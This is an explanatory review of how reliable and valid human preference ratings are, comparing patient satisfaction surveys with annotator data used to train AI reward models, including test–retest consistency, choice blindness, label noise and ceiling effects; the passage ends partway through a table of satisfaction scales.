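# Do Human Preference Ratings Measure Quality? Satisfaction Scores, AI Feedback and Differences Between Groups

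## What a rating is supposed to measure

A human preference rating is a person's judgement of how good something is, given as a number, a point on a scale or a choice between two options. Hospitals and general practices collect ratings from their patients. Companies that develop AI language models, the programs behind chatbots, collect them from people who read the models' answers and mark the ones they like better. The US government bases part of its payments to hospitals on a patient survey, and AI developers train their models to produce the kind of answer that people preferred.

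Nobody can directly observe how good care is or how helpful an answer is. Officials and engineers have only a score, which may rise because the care or the answers improved, but also because patients expected less or the answers got longer. Psychologists and health researchers have worked on this problem for decades. AI researchers took it up late, and *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) notes how little attention they have given to whether their evaluation scores measure what they are supposed to.

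### Reliability and validity

Researchers call the quality a score is meant to measure its *construct*. *Validity* is how well the score reflects the construct and supports the ways people use the score. *Reliability* is how consistently repeated measurements of the same thing give the same score.

A score can be reliable, meaning consistent, without being valid, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to measure. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe an annotator (a person who rates AI answers for a developer) who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". This annotator might give a low mark to a kind, sensible reply to someone whose father has just died, because it contains few facts, and would give it the same mark a month later. The marks would be consistent, but they would measure informativeness when the developer wanted to measure helpfulness.

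Evidence for validity comes in several kinds. Content validity is a matter of coverage: a hospital survey with questions about food and parking alone would miss most of what care is. Criterion validity is agreement with an accepted gold standard, as when a technician checks a new thermometer against a laboratory one. Construct validity, as health researchers use the term, is agreement with hypotheses about how a true measure would behave. Scores for a doctor's listening, for instance, ought to follow other scores for communication more closely than they follow scores for the car park. (Usage varies. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), on AI models as judges of other models' answers, treats content validity as one component of construct validity.)

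*Systematic review of measurement properties of methods for objectively assessing masticatory performance* sets out consensus definitions under which researchers can assess criterion validity only where a gold standard exists. Good care as a whole has no gold standard, and neither does helpfulness, except when someone can check the answer, as with a sum. Most of the evidence about ratings is therefore indirect, and it is only as good as the hypotheses behind it.

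Reliability is easier to quantify. Davey, Roberts and colleagues (2016), in *Test–retest stability of patient experience items*, sent the same questionnaire twice to patients of family doctors in England and received 348 completed pairs, three days to seven weeks apart. They measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when each patient's two answers always match and near 0 when they are unrelated. Across 21 graded questions it averaged 0.67, ranging from 0.44 for ease of getting into the building to 0.77 for willingness to recommend the practice. The people who returned both forms were older and more often white British than those who dropped out, so the average may not hold for every kind of patient.

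Patients whose own answers are consistent may still disagree with each other. In *Psychometric properties of the Press Ganey® Outpatient Medical Practice Survey*, Presson, Zhang and colleagues (2017) analysed 34,503 patients' ratings of 624 clinicians at the University of Utah. Differences between clinicians accounted for only about 6% of the variation in scores, and differences between patients of the same clinician accounted for the rest. One patient's score therefore carries very little information about the clinician.

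An average of several ratings is more reliable than a single rating. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of n ratings has a reliability of nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the reliability of a single rating. If ρ is 0.06, averaging ratings from 30 patients gives a reliability of 0.66, and averaging 50 gives 0.76. *GPAQ-R*, a study of a British questionnaire for assessing GPs, recommends 30 questionnaires for a reliability of 0.7 and 50 for 0.8, which is close to these results.

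### A model of a rating

Averaging removes only the errors that vary at random from one rater to the next. A simple equation separates these from the errors that survive:

rating = perceived quality + expectations + response style + random error

The equation extends classical test theory, which treats any observation as the sum of a true score and an error, according to *The COnsensus-based Standards for the selection of health Measurement INstruments (COSMIN)*. Here the error has a random part (a bad mood, a misread question) and two systematic parts.

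Response style is a habit of using a scale in a certain way, such as favouring its extremes, whatever the subject. Expectations can raise or lower a score. Pedersen, Vaag and colleagues (2026), in *A move toward patient dissatisfaction?*, cite a study of childbirth in which women's satisfaction depended on whether the birth went better or worse than they had expected. A woman who had dreaded the birth could be satisfied because her fears did not come true.

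Suppose patients in two towns receive the same care and perceive it alike, at 75 on a 100-point scale. People in Northtown had hoped for better, which lowers their ratings by 5 points, and they don't tend to rate high or low. People in Southtown had feared worse, which raises their ratings by 5 points, and they like to give top marks, which adds another 5. The average ratings are 70 in Northtown and 85 in Southtown. Another thousand questionnaires from each town would nearly eliminate random error but leave the 15-point gap. These effects can also hide a real difference in care if the town with worse care has more generous raters.

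Any of the terms may vary by group, including perceived quality, since some groups may get worse care. Comparing groups fairly requires what psychometricians call *measurement invariance*, which means that people in different groups who perceive the same quality give the same score. The equation is also a simplification because it ignores ceiling effects, in which scores cluster at the top of the scale.

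### What patients rate

Survey designers have tried to reduce the effect of expectations on ratings by changing the question. *What Is Patient Experience?*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, distinguishes *patient satisfaction*, which depends on whether care met the patient's expectations, from *patient experience*, which concerns whether or how often something happened. In an example from Pedersen and colleagues, a patient reports an experience when she states that she received information about treatment options, and expresses satisfaction when she judges whether the treatment suited her situation.

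Fry seems to overstate the difference between patient experience and satisfaction in *What Is Patient Experience and How Does CAHPS Measure It?* by calling experience an objective assessment and satisfaction a subjective one. A patient who reports how often a nurse explained things clearly still has to decide what counts as clear, and her standard may come from what she is used to. Pedersen and colleagues also point out that most experience questionnaires contain questions of both kinds.

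Gill and White (2009), in *A critical review of patient satisfaction*, found that the construct had little standardisation, low reliability and uncertain validity. The criticism of reliability does not fit the better-tested surveys. In the English retest study, the general satisfaction question had a reliability of 0.74. The doubt about validity is harder to answer, because a doctor who rightly refuses a harmful treatment may leave the patient dissatisfied. Defenders of satisfaction scores mostly accept this, but reply that an assessment needs both the patient's evaluation and other information, such as how well the patient is functioning.

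Four survey programmes supply much of the evidence on patients' ratings:

- **CAHPS** (Consumer Assessment of Healthcare Providers and Systems) is a family of US surveys, which AHRQ's *About the CAHPS Program and Surveys* dates to 1995. They concentrate on matters that patients are best placed to judge, such as communication and access.
- **HCAHPS** is the hospital version. According to CMS's *HCAHPS Fact Sheet* (2024), from the agency that runs the US public insurance programme Medicare, it has 32 items, and 22 of them concern how often or whether patients experienced some aspect of care. HCAHPS results make up 25% of the performance score to which Medicare links part of a hospital's payment.
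- **Press Ganey**, a survey vendor, supplies the questionnaire that the Utah researchers examined. Patients grade 24 aspects of an outpatient visit from "very poor" to "very good", so it leans towards satisfaction.
- **The GP Patient Survey** covers general practice in England. Ipsos' *2026 GP Patient Survey results released* (2026) gives 654,714 responses, a response rate of 22.1%, and 76.7% of patients with a good overall experience of their practice.

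Even HCAHPS includes evaluations among its 11 public measures: an overall rating of the hospital and the patient's willingness to recommend it. CMS also adjusts the scores for patient characteristics that affect answers but are outside a hospital's control, so it accepts that raw scores reflect more than the hospital's performance.

All these surveys leave out *technical quality*, which is whether the doctor makes the right diagnosis and gives the right treatment. *Interpersonal quality* is whether the doctor listens, explains and shows concern. Campbell, Smith and colleagues (2009), in *The GP Patient Survey for use in primary care*, deliberately left out technical care when they redesigned the English survey. Earlier research, some of it unpublished, had suggested that patients confuse the two and judge a doctor's competence partly by manner.

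In the model, perceived quality can differ from actual quality even when expectations and response style don't affect the rating. For example, a patient may never learn that a dose was wrong. The survey's results were still meant to help determine how about £65 million of GPs' pay was distributed in 2008/9. That use is defensible as a reward for access and courtesy, but rewarding good medicine this way would require separate evidence that courteous practices also treat people correctly.

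### From preferences to a reward

AI developers mostly use comparisons where hospitals use scales. Their method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), has three steps:

1. People compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Such a choice is a *pairwise preference*.
2. Developers fit a *reward model*, a second AI model that learns from these choices to give any answer a numerical score.
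3. They train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

Developers commonly fit the reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians devised for ranking things from paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the rewards of the two answers. If A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, the difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the predicted chance that a rater picks A is 1/1.37, or 73%. Equal rewards give 50%. Fitting uses the same formula to calculate rewards from raters' choices. If 75% of raters chose A, A's reward should exceed B's by the natural logarithm of 0.75/0.25, about 1.1.

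The predicted chance that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Rewards of 102 and 101 give the same 73% as any other pair one point apart, so a reward has no natural zero and cannot serve as an absolute grade. A bad answer can still win a comparison if the other answer is worse.

Comparing two answers has an advantage over rating each on a scale. When one person judges both answers, a habit of generous marking would raise both equally, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The rater's expectations don't affect it either, if they apply equally to both answers. But the comparison can still be biased by any difference between the answers that sways the rater without making one of them better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two examples: longer answers look more helpful, and raters may prefer a fluent answer that is wrong.

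*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the standard formula also assumes all annotators share one underlying preference mechanism, so it attributes differences in their choices to chance. A common extension multiplies the difference in rewards by a separate factor β for each annotator. If A's reward is higher by 1, an annotator with a β of 2 picks A 88% of the time, and one with a β of 0.5 picks A 62% of the time.

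That allows for careful and careless raters who want the same thing, but not for raters who want different things. If A wins 75% of comparisons, each rater may be choosing A three times out of four, or three quarters of the raters may always choose A while the rest always choose B. The standard formula gives a difference of 1.1 between A and B in both cases.

Ghafouri and colleagues question whether each person has a preference before the developer asks for one, and whether the rating task captures it. They accept that both conditions plausibly hold when one answer is clearly better, but have doubts about contested matters, such as whether an answer is harmful or politically neutral.

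### What would show that a rating is valid

One test of a rating is whether it agrees with an independent measure. *Establishing the validity of English GP Patient Survey items evaluating out-of-hours care* (Mounce, Barry and colleagues, 2015) compared questions from the GP survey with a second questionnaire that the same patients filled in. Agreement between the two is modest evidence because they are not fully independent. Each patient brings the same expectations and response style to both forms, so the scores would correlate even if everyone had perceived identical care. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) makes the general point that several indicators may agree because they share a bias. The Utah study also has this weakness, since it treated correlations between the Press Ganey scales and the same survey's overall questions as support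 for validity.

Checks that don't rely on the rater's judgment, such as an audit of medical records or a fact-check of a chatbot's answer, provide stronger evidence. But a score that disagrees with such a check isn't necessarily invalid, because validity depends on what the score is used for. If patients' scores for respectful treatment are unrelated to survival, they fail as a measure of medical skill but may still be a valid measure of respect, which patients are best placed to judge.

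A second test is whether the same person gives the same material a similar score each time. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, in which the same person had rated both. In 136 of them, about a fifth, the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person gave the same short greeting 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. A greeting offers little to judge, so that case is weaker evidence against ratings of substantial answers, but a score that varies this much for identical text cannot be measuring a fixed quality of that text.

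The remaining requirement is that the rating question means the same thing to every group. Repeating the ratings can't test this, because annotators who all read "helpful" as "informative" would still pass every consistency check. Researchers can detect such differences by interviewing raters about how they understood the question. They can also give different groups a *standardised vignette*, an identical written or filmed case, so that any difference between the groups' scores must come from the raters.

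## How a person arrives at a rating

Suppose a patient receives a questionnaire two weeks after seeing her doctor, and one item asks how good the doctor was at explaining things. She decides what counts as explaining, recalls the appointment, and picks something to compare it with, perhaps her previous doctor or her idea of what doctors owe their patients. She then forms an opinion and chooses the box closest to it. An annotator rating a chatbot's answer goes through much the same steps but doesn't need to recall the answer, which is on the screen. Any of these steps can go wrong, and the score alone doesn't show which one did.

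### Errors at each step

Doctors have several explanations for how patients get ratings wrong. For *Doctors' engagements with patient experience surveys in primary and secondary care* (2016), Farrington, Burt and colleagues interviewed 41 doctors in England who had recently received survey results about themselves. One GP thought that patients who didn't understand the questionnaire ticked whatever box they liked. Another said that patients who had a bad time at reception marked the doctor down as well. Psychologists call this a halo effect, and it can affect ratings of AI answers too. A surgeon recalled that after the same operation, one patient gave a four out of six and another gave a six. The surgeon attributed the difference to mood and worry.

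These opinions come from people who had just seen their own marks and had an obvious interest in explaining away the low ones. But some also thought that patients were too generous, which is harder to explain by self-interest.

Annotators sometimes misread replies that are right in front of them. In PRISM, a dataset of chatbot ratings, one chatbot malfunctioned and repeated the user's message word for word. One annotator gave this non-answer 1 out of 100 once and 47 another time. Ghafouri and colleagues infer that the annotator hadn't read the reply properly when giving it 47.

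Even careful raters can disagree with each other, or with their own earlier ratings, when they choose different standards. Another PRISM annotator gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same noncommittal reply to a question about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The reply looks good to someone who values balance and evasive to someone who wants a straight answer, and one person can want either on different days. Groups of people may also differ in how they read the question.

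Even when a patient has a clear opinion, a numerical rating leaves out the reasons for it. Pedersen and colleagues discuss a trial of an online treatment for anxiety in which 11 of 38 patients were neutral or only somewhat satisfied. The score would be the same whether those patients had trouble logging in, which is a technical fault for the developers to fix, or found that the programme had little to do with their problems, in which case the treatment may be wrong for them.

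### Expectations, gratitude and blame

*Patient- and person-reports on healthcare*, an essay on definitions, points out that if patients judge care against their expectations, the less they expect, the more satisfied they will be. A hospital could therefore raise its scores by improving care or by lowering patients' expectations.

Researchers disagree about what counts as an expectation. Pedersen and colleagues note that it might include preferences, needs and fears as well as predictions, and these can conflict. A patient might predict a two-hour wait but think she is entitled to a short one. If she then waits two hours, the wait matches her prediction but is longer than she thinks it should be. Knowing only that satisfaction depends on expectations, we can't predict how she will rate the clinic.

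Williams, Coyle and Healy (1998), in *The meaning of patient satisfaction*, studied how patients get from an experience to a rating. They interviewed 29 current or recent users of mental health services in the British National Health Service. Each interview began without a fixed structure, and the researchers then discussed the person's answers to the CSQ 18B, a well-tested satisfaction questionnaire. People often described their experiences as good or bad, and many who had ticked "satisfied" reported a variety of bad experiences.

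Williams and colleagues proposed that a bad experience lowers a patient's rating only if the patient thinks that the service was supposed to do what it failed to do (*duty*) and that the failure was its fault (*culpability*). *Considering quality of care for young adults with diabetes in Ireland* applies this idea to patients who were highly satisfied with services even when they identified problems. Some thought the services should have given them easier access to consultants, but they mostly didn't hold the services responsible and often blamed the Irish government instead.

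Patients can reasonably excuse a nurse for a shortage she didn't cause, but their scores are then an unreliable record of what happened. A health ministry that used satisfaction scores to measure the effects of its own budget cuts might find none, because patients who blamed the ministry would not have given the clinics lower scores.

Twenty-nine interviews can't establish how common this is. Larger surveys find the same mismatch between scores and comments, though they are less informative about the cause. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study of 976 discharged patients in which 45% suggested improvements when an interviewer asked, but a suggestion may not be a complaint. *The importance of combining open-ended and closed-ended questions*, which analyses a national hospital survey in Israel, gives more direct evidence. Patients there strongly tended to report high satisfaction even when they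 also wrote about something that had gone wrong. The researchers could not rule out that the complaints were too minor to affect the score, although they point out that writing a comment takes effort.

The mismatch was much more common for doctors and nurses than for hospital conditions, so patients may be reluctant to give low marks to the people who looked after them. One likely reason is gratitude. A hospital doctor in the English interviews often heard patients apologise for taking up doctors' time, and suspected that the same attitude produced favourable ratings. Another likely reason is fear of losing access to care. *Psychometric and qualitative assessment of the Client Satisfaction Questionnaire-8 (CSQ-8)*, a study of Syrian users of mental health and psychosocial services, notes that this fear may keep people who depend on a few available services from criticising them. It adds that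 people in humanitarian settings often have low expectations because they have experienced poor care and discrimination.

The Israeli comments can't show whether patients were grateful, afraid or forgiving. It would help to know, because a credible promise of anonymity might reduce fear but would do little about gratitude.

### Opinions that people form on the spot

A paid annotator may have no opinion about a chatbot's answer until the developer asks for one. This is a more likely problem than gratitude or fear, since the annotator has little reason to feel either towards a chatbot.

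In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to some political questions correlated only weakly with their answers to the same questions at another time. Many seemed to be answering at random. Ghafouri and colleagues, who review this survey research, use the term *non-attitudes* for answers that people give without having a real opinion, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Adding an "I don't know" option to a survey can greatly change the distribution of answers.

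A *constructed preference* is a judgement that someone forms in response to a question. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often don't already have a complete ranking of the options. They have considerations that matter to them, but which ones come to mind depends on how the question is asked. Someone may choose A over B but rate B higher on a scale. People also respond differently to the same treatment when it is described by its 90% survival rate rather than its 10% mortality rate.

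People may not know what influenced their choices. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position, and they explained their choices by differences that didn't exist.

A constructed preference can still be useful for training. If an annotator picks A over B in 75% of contexts, she has a weak preference for A, and Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on it is defensible. A non-attitude offers nothing to train on. If an annotator's choices follow the wording of the prompt, a reward model trained on them may learn to respond to the wording too.

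### Repeated and reworded items

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these problems in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful requests to a chatbot are. In both datasets, they counted a person's scores for two similar items as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points, about one standard deviation of the differences between a person's scores.

Of the 683 pairs in PRISM, 136 (a fifth) were inconsistent, but not all of these were exact repeats. All but one had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical answers, and in only 44 of those 65 did both answers come from the same chatbot. In the 71 pairs whose answers were not identical, the answers differed at least slightly, so the annotator could have had a good reason to score them differently. The paper does not report how many of the 683 pairs had identical answers, so the rate of inconsistency for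 exact repeats is unknown.

In the same analysis, the paper reports that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs, a more alarming figure but probably a less reliable one. It seems to come from a much larger pool, described in an appendix, of 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold, with an inconsistency rate of 55%. A pool that large probably includes many different answers to the same prompt, which developers want annotators to score differently.

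The researchers then classified the 44 exact repeats by hand, using features such as the type of content and the quality of the answer:

| Classification | Cases | Example | Scores from one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | The reply about Kanye West | 87, 54 |
| Misreading or confusion about the task | 4 | A reply that repeated the user's message | 47, 1 |
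| Real but unsettled view | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement | 63, 85 |

Annotators also gave erratic scores in exchanges that weren't greetings. Another annotator gave scores of 89 and 15 to an accurate explanation of the rules for burying a geocache, a container that players of a treasure-hunting game look for. But all 44 cases in the table were chosen because their scores were inconsistent, so a developer can't use it to estimate what share of ordinary ratings are non-attitudes.

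The researchers classified all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and other small talk as non-attitudes, and they also treat this as support for the scheme. This support is weak because they used the type of content to decide on the classification. They acknowledge that other people might classify borderline cases differently.

PluriHarms has no exact repeats, so the consistency test used seven pairs of similar requests, which up to 100 people had rated. Of the resulting 673 pairs of scores, 240 (35.7%) were at least 15 points apart. That rate is misleading because the researchers thought the requests in four of the seven pairs deserved different scores. In one pair, one request was for a story about children tormenting a cat and the other was for a more graphic version with injuries. By the appendix's figures, about 106 of the 240 "inconsistencies" came from people who rated the worse request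 more than 15 points higher, as the researchers thought they should.

The three pairs that differed only in wording are better evidence. Raters scored both requests in a pair 281 times, and in 47 cases (16.7%) the two scores were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown. A single researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and a rater might reasonably see some difference between these two, but a 100-point gap is hard to justify. In the four pairs that weren't equivalent, people rated the milder request as worse by more than 15 points in 31 of 392 cases.

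Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether inconsistent people change the labels that a developer would end up with. For this they used a different measure, the *inconsistency ratio*, which doesn't involve repeated items. They grouped requests into themes such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated:

inconsistency ratio = variance of a person's scores within a theme / expected variance of the same number of that person's scores chosen at random

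A ratio near 1 means that a person's scores for similar requests, such as those about privacy, vary about as much as their scores for unrelated requests. The average ratio was below 1, so most people scored similar requests more consistently than randomly grouped ones.

The researchers then simulated a small annotation project. For each request, they repeatedly drew five people and took the majority's verdict on whether it was harmful, counting scores above 50 as harmful. They compared the results from everyone with those from the half with lower inconsistency ratios. According to the paper, filtering out the more inconsistent people flipped the majority label for 18.6% of requests. The appendix lists 17 flipped requests when only the more consistent half voted, but doesn't state the total behind the percentage. The more consistent half also rated harm 13.2 points higher on average.

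The filtered labels may not be better. Suppose one person gives every privacy request a 90, and another gives 20 to the mild ones and 90 to the serious ones. The second person's ratings vary more within the theme and so look less consistent, but that person may be judging more carefully. The first person also has the higher average, so some of the link between consistency and severity could come from how the ratio is calculated. The labels clearly depend on whose ratings a developer keeps, but whether this kind of filtering improves a reward model is untested, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge.

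### Choices that people fail to recognise

Wu tested how firmly annotators hold their preferences by secretly switching some of their choices. Fifty people recruited through the website Prolific each picked the better answer in 20 pairs of AI answers. For half of the pairs, they also explained their choice on a second page, which showed only one answer. For four of those ten pairs, the page showed the answer they had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

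People objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. Thirty-nine of the 50 people missed all four of their swaps. The rate was similar, at 87%, in an earlier experiment where researchers secretly swapped photographs of faces that people had chosen between. Psychologists call this failure to notice a swap *choice blindness*.

One participant chose a reply that used the planet Venus to explain Lucifer's title "morning star". The next page showed the rejected reply, which claimed that Lucifer was itself a planet. The participant praised this reply for being specific and accurate.

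Only some of the 91% involved that kind of reversal. Wu used AI models, with some manual checking, to work out which answer each explanation was about. In 42 of the 200 cases (21%), the explanation matched the swapped answer, as in the Lucifer example. In 69 cases it matched the answer the person had originally chosen, so the person may have remembered the choice without noticing the swap, or noticed it and not objected. Another 71 explanations were too vague to match either answer. Nine people who had not objected to any swap described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards.

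Wu replies that hidden awareness makes no difference to a developer, who collects only the labels. But in an ordinary annotation project nobody swaps the answers after the annotator has chosen, so the original label stands. The experiment shows that many people hold these preferences loosely, which suggests they might choose differently another time, though it didn't test whether they would.

The answers may also have been hard to tell apart. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, and random choice would give about 50%. Someone who barely preferred one answer has little reason to remember which it was.

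### Which errors average out

Defenders of preference data can reply that choices are stable when one answer is clearly better, and the reworded pairs in PluriHarms give this some support. For a plainly harmless question about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, 89% of people gave both wordings scores within 15 points of each other, compared with 58% for the reactor request.

Another reply is that random errors matter little in a large dataset. The Bradley–Terry formula, which turns choices into rewards, shows why. Let p be the share of raters who prefer A to B, and suppose that someone then reverses a random fraction s of the labels. The share of labels favouring A becomes:

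p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s

If p is 0.9 and s is 0.3, that is 0.63 + 0.03, or 0.66. A's lead in reward falls by more than two thirds, from ln(0.9/0.1), about 2.2, to ln(0.66/0.34), about 0.7. A stays ahead until s reaches 0.5.

Wu found much the same pattern in practice. He trained reward models on 160,800 human comparisons after randomly reversing up to half of the labels. He then tested the models on 8,552 comparisons with the original labels, measuring *pairwise accuracy*, which is how often a model gives the higher reward to the answer people preferred. Reversing 10% of the training labels lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, and reversing 30% lowered it by 4.5. At 50%, where the labels carry no information, accuracy fell by 17.4 points, to chance level.

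The average difference in reward between preferred and rejected answers shrank much faster. It halved when Wu reversed about 16% of the labels for the smaller of two models and 33% for the larger. A developer who checked only pairwise accuracy would see little of this. The damage showed up when Wu used the reward models to choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, then scored the chosen answers with a model trained on the original labels. The chosen answers improved less as the proportion of reversed labels rose, and at 50% they were no better than a random pick. The corrupted models still gave their chosen answers higher scores as the number of candidates grew.

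The effect of labeling errors also depends on which labels are wrong. Reversing the 30% of comparisons that were closest nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the clearest 30% left it largely intact. Since people probably waver most on close calls, Wu considers real annotation errors more dangerous than random ones. That may overstate the danger, because an undecided annotator would get about half of the close calls wrong, and this test reversed all of them.

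Hiring more raters of the same kind would not remove errors that mostly point in one direction. Two of the reworded pairs in PluriHarms show how these differ from errors that cancel out. One pair asked how to find weaknesses in an app by reverse-engineering it, and 22% of people gave the two versions scores more than 30 points apart. Some scored one wording higher and some the other, so the averages were close, at 48.2 and 49.3. For the reactor requests, 24% of people were that inconsistent, but they mostly scored the same wording higher, and the averages were 79.6 and 64.7.

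## Scores that bunch at the top of the scale

Extra raters also can't recover differences that the scale never recorded. A patient who thought her care was good and another who thought it was the best she had ever had may both tick "very good", because the form offers nothing higher. When many people tick the top option, the scores have a *ceiling effect*. Statisticians call these scores censored, because they can tell only that each patient was at least satisfied enough to tick that box.

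### What a ceiling hides

Suppose that satisfaction among a hospital's patients follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, and that everyone above 0 ticks the top box. The hospital's *top-box score* is the share of patients who do so. Four hospitals that differ only in average satisfaction would get these scores:

| Hospital | Average satisfaction | Top-box score |
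|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 78.8% |
| B | 1.3 | 90.3% |
| C | 1.8 | 96.4% |
| D | 2.3 | 98.9% |

B's patients are more satisfied than A's by 0.5, and D's are more satisfied than C's by the same amount. B's score is 11.5 points higher than A's, but D's is only 2.5 points higher than C's because nearly all of C's patients already tick the top box.

The smaller gap is harder to distinguish from chance. A rough test is whether a gap is at least twice its standard error. Hospitals A and B would each need about 77 questionnaires for their gap to pass this test, and C and D would each need about 285. If researchers could measure satisfaction directly, 32 measurements from each hospital would be enough for either pair.

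A ceiling can hide differences between groups of patients in the same way. Suppose younger patients are less satisfied than older ones by 0.5 at every hospital. A hospital where the two groups average 0.8 and 1.3 would report a gap of 11.5 points, and one where they average 1.8 and 2.3 would report a gap of 2.5 points. A regulator might conclude that the second hospital treats younger and older patients more equally, when its scores just have less room to differ. The ceiling alone would make group differences look larger where care is poor.

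Al Salman, Kopp and colleagues (2020) surveyed 161 orthopaedic patients in a US city for *What Are the Priming and Ceiling Effects of One Experience Measure*. They found no link between satisfaction and age, sex, ethnicity, education or income, and suspect that a ceiling effect masked the real influences. This is possible, but the scores would look much the same if the groups were equally satisfied.

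Bunching at the top of the scale also weakens correlations. Suppose the results of a medical records audit have a correlation of 0.5 with patients' satisfaction. If the survey records only whether each patient ticked the top box, the correlation falls to about 0.35 at hospital A and 0.14 at hospital D. A researcher who studied only hospital D might conclude that patients' opinions have little to do with the audit results.

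In *Patient-Centered Fertility Care in Kazakhstan* (Kushtekova, Nogayeva and colleagues, 2026), 79.1% of patients at two fertility clinics in Almaty rated their care 10 out of 10 overall. Their answers about particular aspects of care, such as information and privacy, did not significantly improve predictions of the overall rating (p = 0.080). This may be because so many overall ratings were at the top of the scale, or because several of the scores for particular aspects had poor internal consistency. The data are also doubtful, since 100 of the 273 patient records exactly matched an earlier one and the researchers couldn't establish whether they were duplicates.

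Rankings also become unstable. Suppose two doctors' patients have average satisfaction of 1.8 and 2.3, and each doctor is scored on 50 top-box answers. The doctor with the higher average would score lower in about 10% of cases and tie in about 21%. With direct measurements of satisfaction from the same number of patients, that doctor would score lower in less than 1% of cases.

These examples are representative of surveys that publish only top-box scores, but they overstate the problem for surveys that average several answer options, because an average also uses the difference between "good" and "fair".

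### Percentile ranks in the Press Ganey survey

The Utah study of the Press Ganey outpatient survey shows how much scores can bunch on an ordinary satisfaction questionnaire. Each question has five possible answers, from "very poor" to "very good", scored 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100. Presson and colleagues found that the share of patients choosing "very good" ranged from 55.4% for waiting time to 84.1% for the clinician's friendliness. Across all 24 questions, 29.3% of surveys had a perfect total score of 100. No more than 2.1% of patients chose "very poor" on any question.

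Scores also bunch at the top when surveys ask about patients' experiences. Presson and colleagues cite ceilings of 40–95% on questions in a CAHPS survey for US clinics, and 25.1–76% on a Dutch version of the hospital survey.

Converting scores to percentiles makes bunching matter more. The second-highest total score in Utah was 99.5. One method defines a score's percentile as the share of surveys with that score or less. This puts 100 at the 100th percentile and 99.5 at the 70.7th, because the 29.3% of surveys with perfect scores rank above it. Another method puts tied scores in the middle of the ranks they share, which places 100 at the 85.4th percentile and 99.5 at the 70.4th. Losing half a point from a perfect score therefore lowers a survey's percentile by about 29 or 15 points, depending on the method.

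Presson and colleagues warn that a clinician's rank could fall this far from one quarter to the next. Such a drop seems realistic only for a clinician with very few surveys, because 29.3% is the share of individual surveys with a perfect score. If each survey has that chance of being perfect, a clinician with five surveys would average exactly 100 about once in 460 quarters.

The observed changes are better evidence. Among clinicians who had a perfect score in at least one quarter, the median change between consecutive quarters was 6.5 points in raw score and 33.9 or 26.1 in percentile. Among the other clinicians, it was 3.1 points in raw score and 9.2 or 8.0 in percentile. The study attributes all of the 3.3- to 3.7-fold difference in percentile changes to the ceiling. But the raw scores of clinicians with a perfect quarter also changed twice as much, probably because many of them had few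 patients. Per point of raw change, their percentiles moved 1.6 to 1.8 times as much as those of the other clinicians, which is a fairer estimate of the ceiling's effect.

Press Ganey itself ranks hospitals against others across the country. The Utah researchers think those ranks may be unstable too, but they had data from only one institution.

### Attempts to redesign the scale

An obvious remedy for bunching is to add more points to the scale. In *Designing questionnaires* (Dell-Kuster, Sanjuan and colleagues, 2014), 2,400 inpatients at a Swiss university hospital answered five questions twice, once by choosing from three or four labelled answers and once on a scale from 0 to 10 labelled only at the ends.

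| Question | Chose the best labelled answer | Gave a 10 | Gave a 9 or 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would return to the hospital | 73% | 67% | 80% |
| Quality of treatment | 57% | 52% | 74% |
| Doctors' answers to questions | 77% | 54% | 69% |
| Nurses' answers to questions | 80% | 48% | 65% |
| Respect and dignity | 90% | 69% | 84% |

The researchers concluded that the longer scale did not substantially reduce the ceiling, but their figures are mixed. The share of top answers barely changed for the two questions with four labelled answers, but fell by 21 to 32 percentage points for the three questions with three. On every question, about two thirds or more of patients still gave a 9 or 10. The scale may not be the only cause of these changes, because the two forms also differed in wording and question order, and the labelled form listed the favourable answers first.

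Earlier studies conflict. Dell-Kuster and colleagues cite one in which a 5-point scale with a label on every point gave fairly symmetrical scores, while a 10-point scale with labels only at the ends gave scores heavily bunched at the top. Labels at the ends may attract answers. Dell-Kuster and colleagues also cite successes with *unbalanced* scales, which offer more favourable answers than unfavourable ones, so that satisfied patients have more answers to choose from.

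Kleiss, Kortlever and colleagues (2020), in *A Comparison of 4 Single-Question Measures of Patient Satisfaction*, randomly assigned 258 orthopaedic patients to one of four scales for answering the question "How helpful was this visit?" They made the top answer harder to choose on three of the scales by wording it "One of the most helpful doctor visits I have ever had".

| Scale | Patients | Gave the top score | Net Promoter Score |
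|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10, with five labels | 62 | 21% | 35 |
| Five labelled points | 70 | 20% | 16 |
| Slider from 0 to 100, numbers visible | 67 | 34% | 67 |
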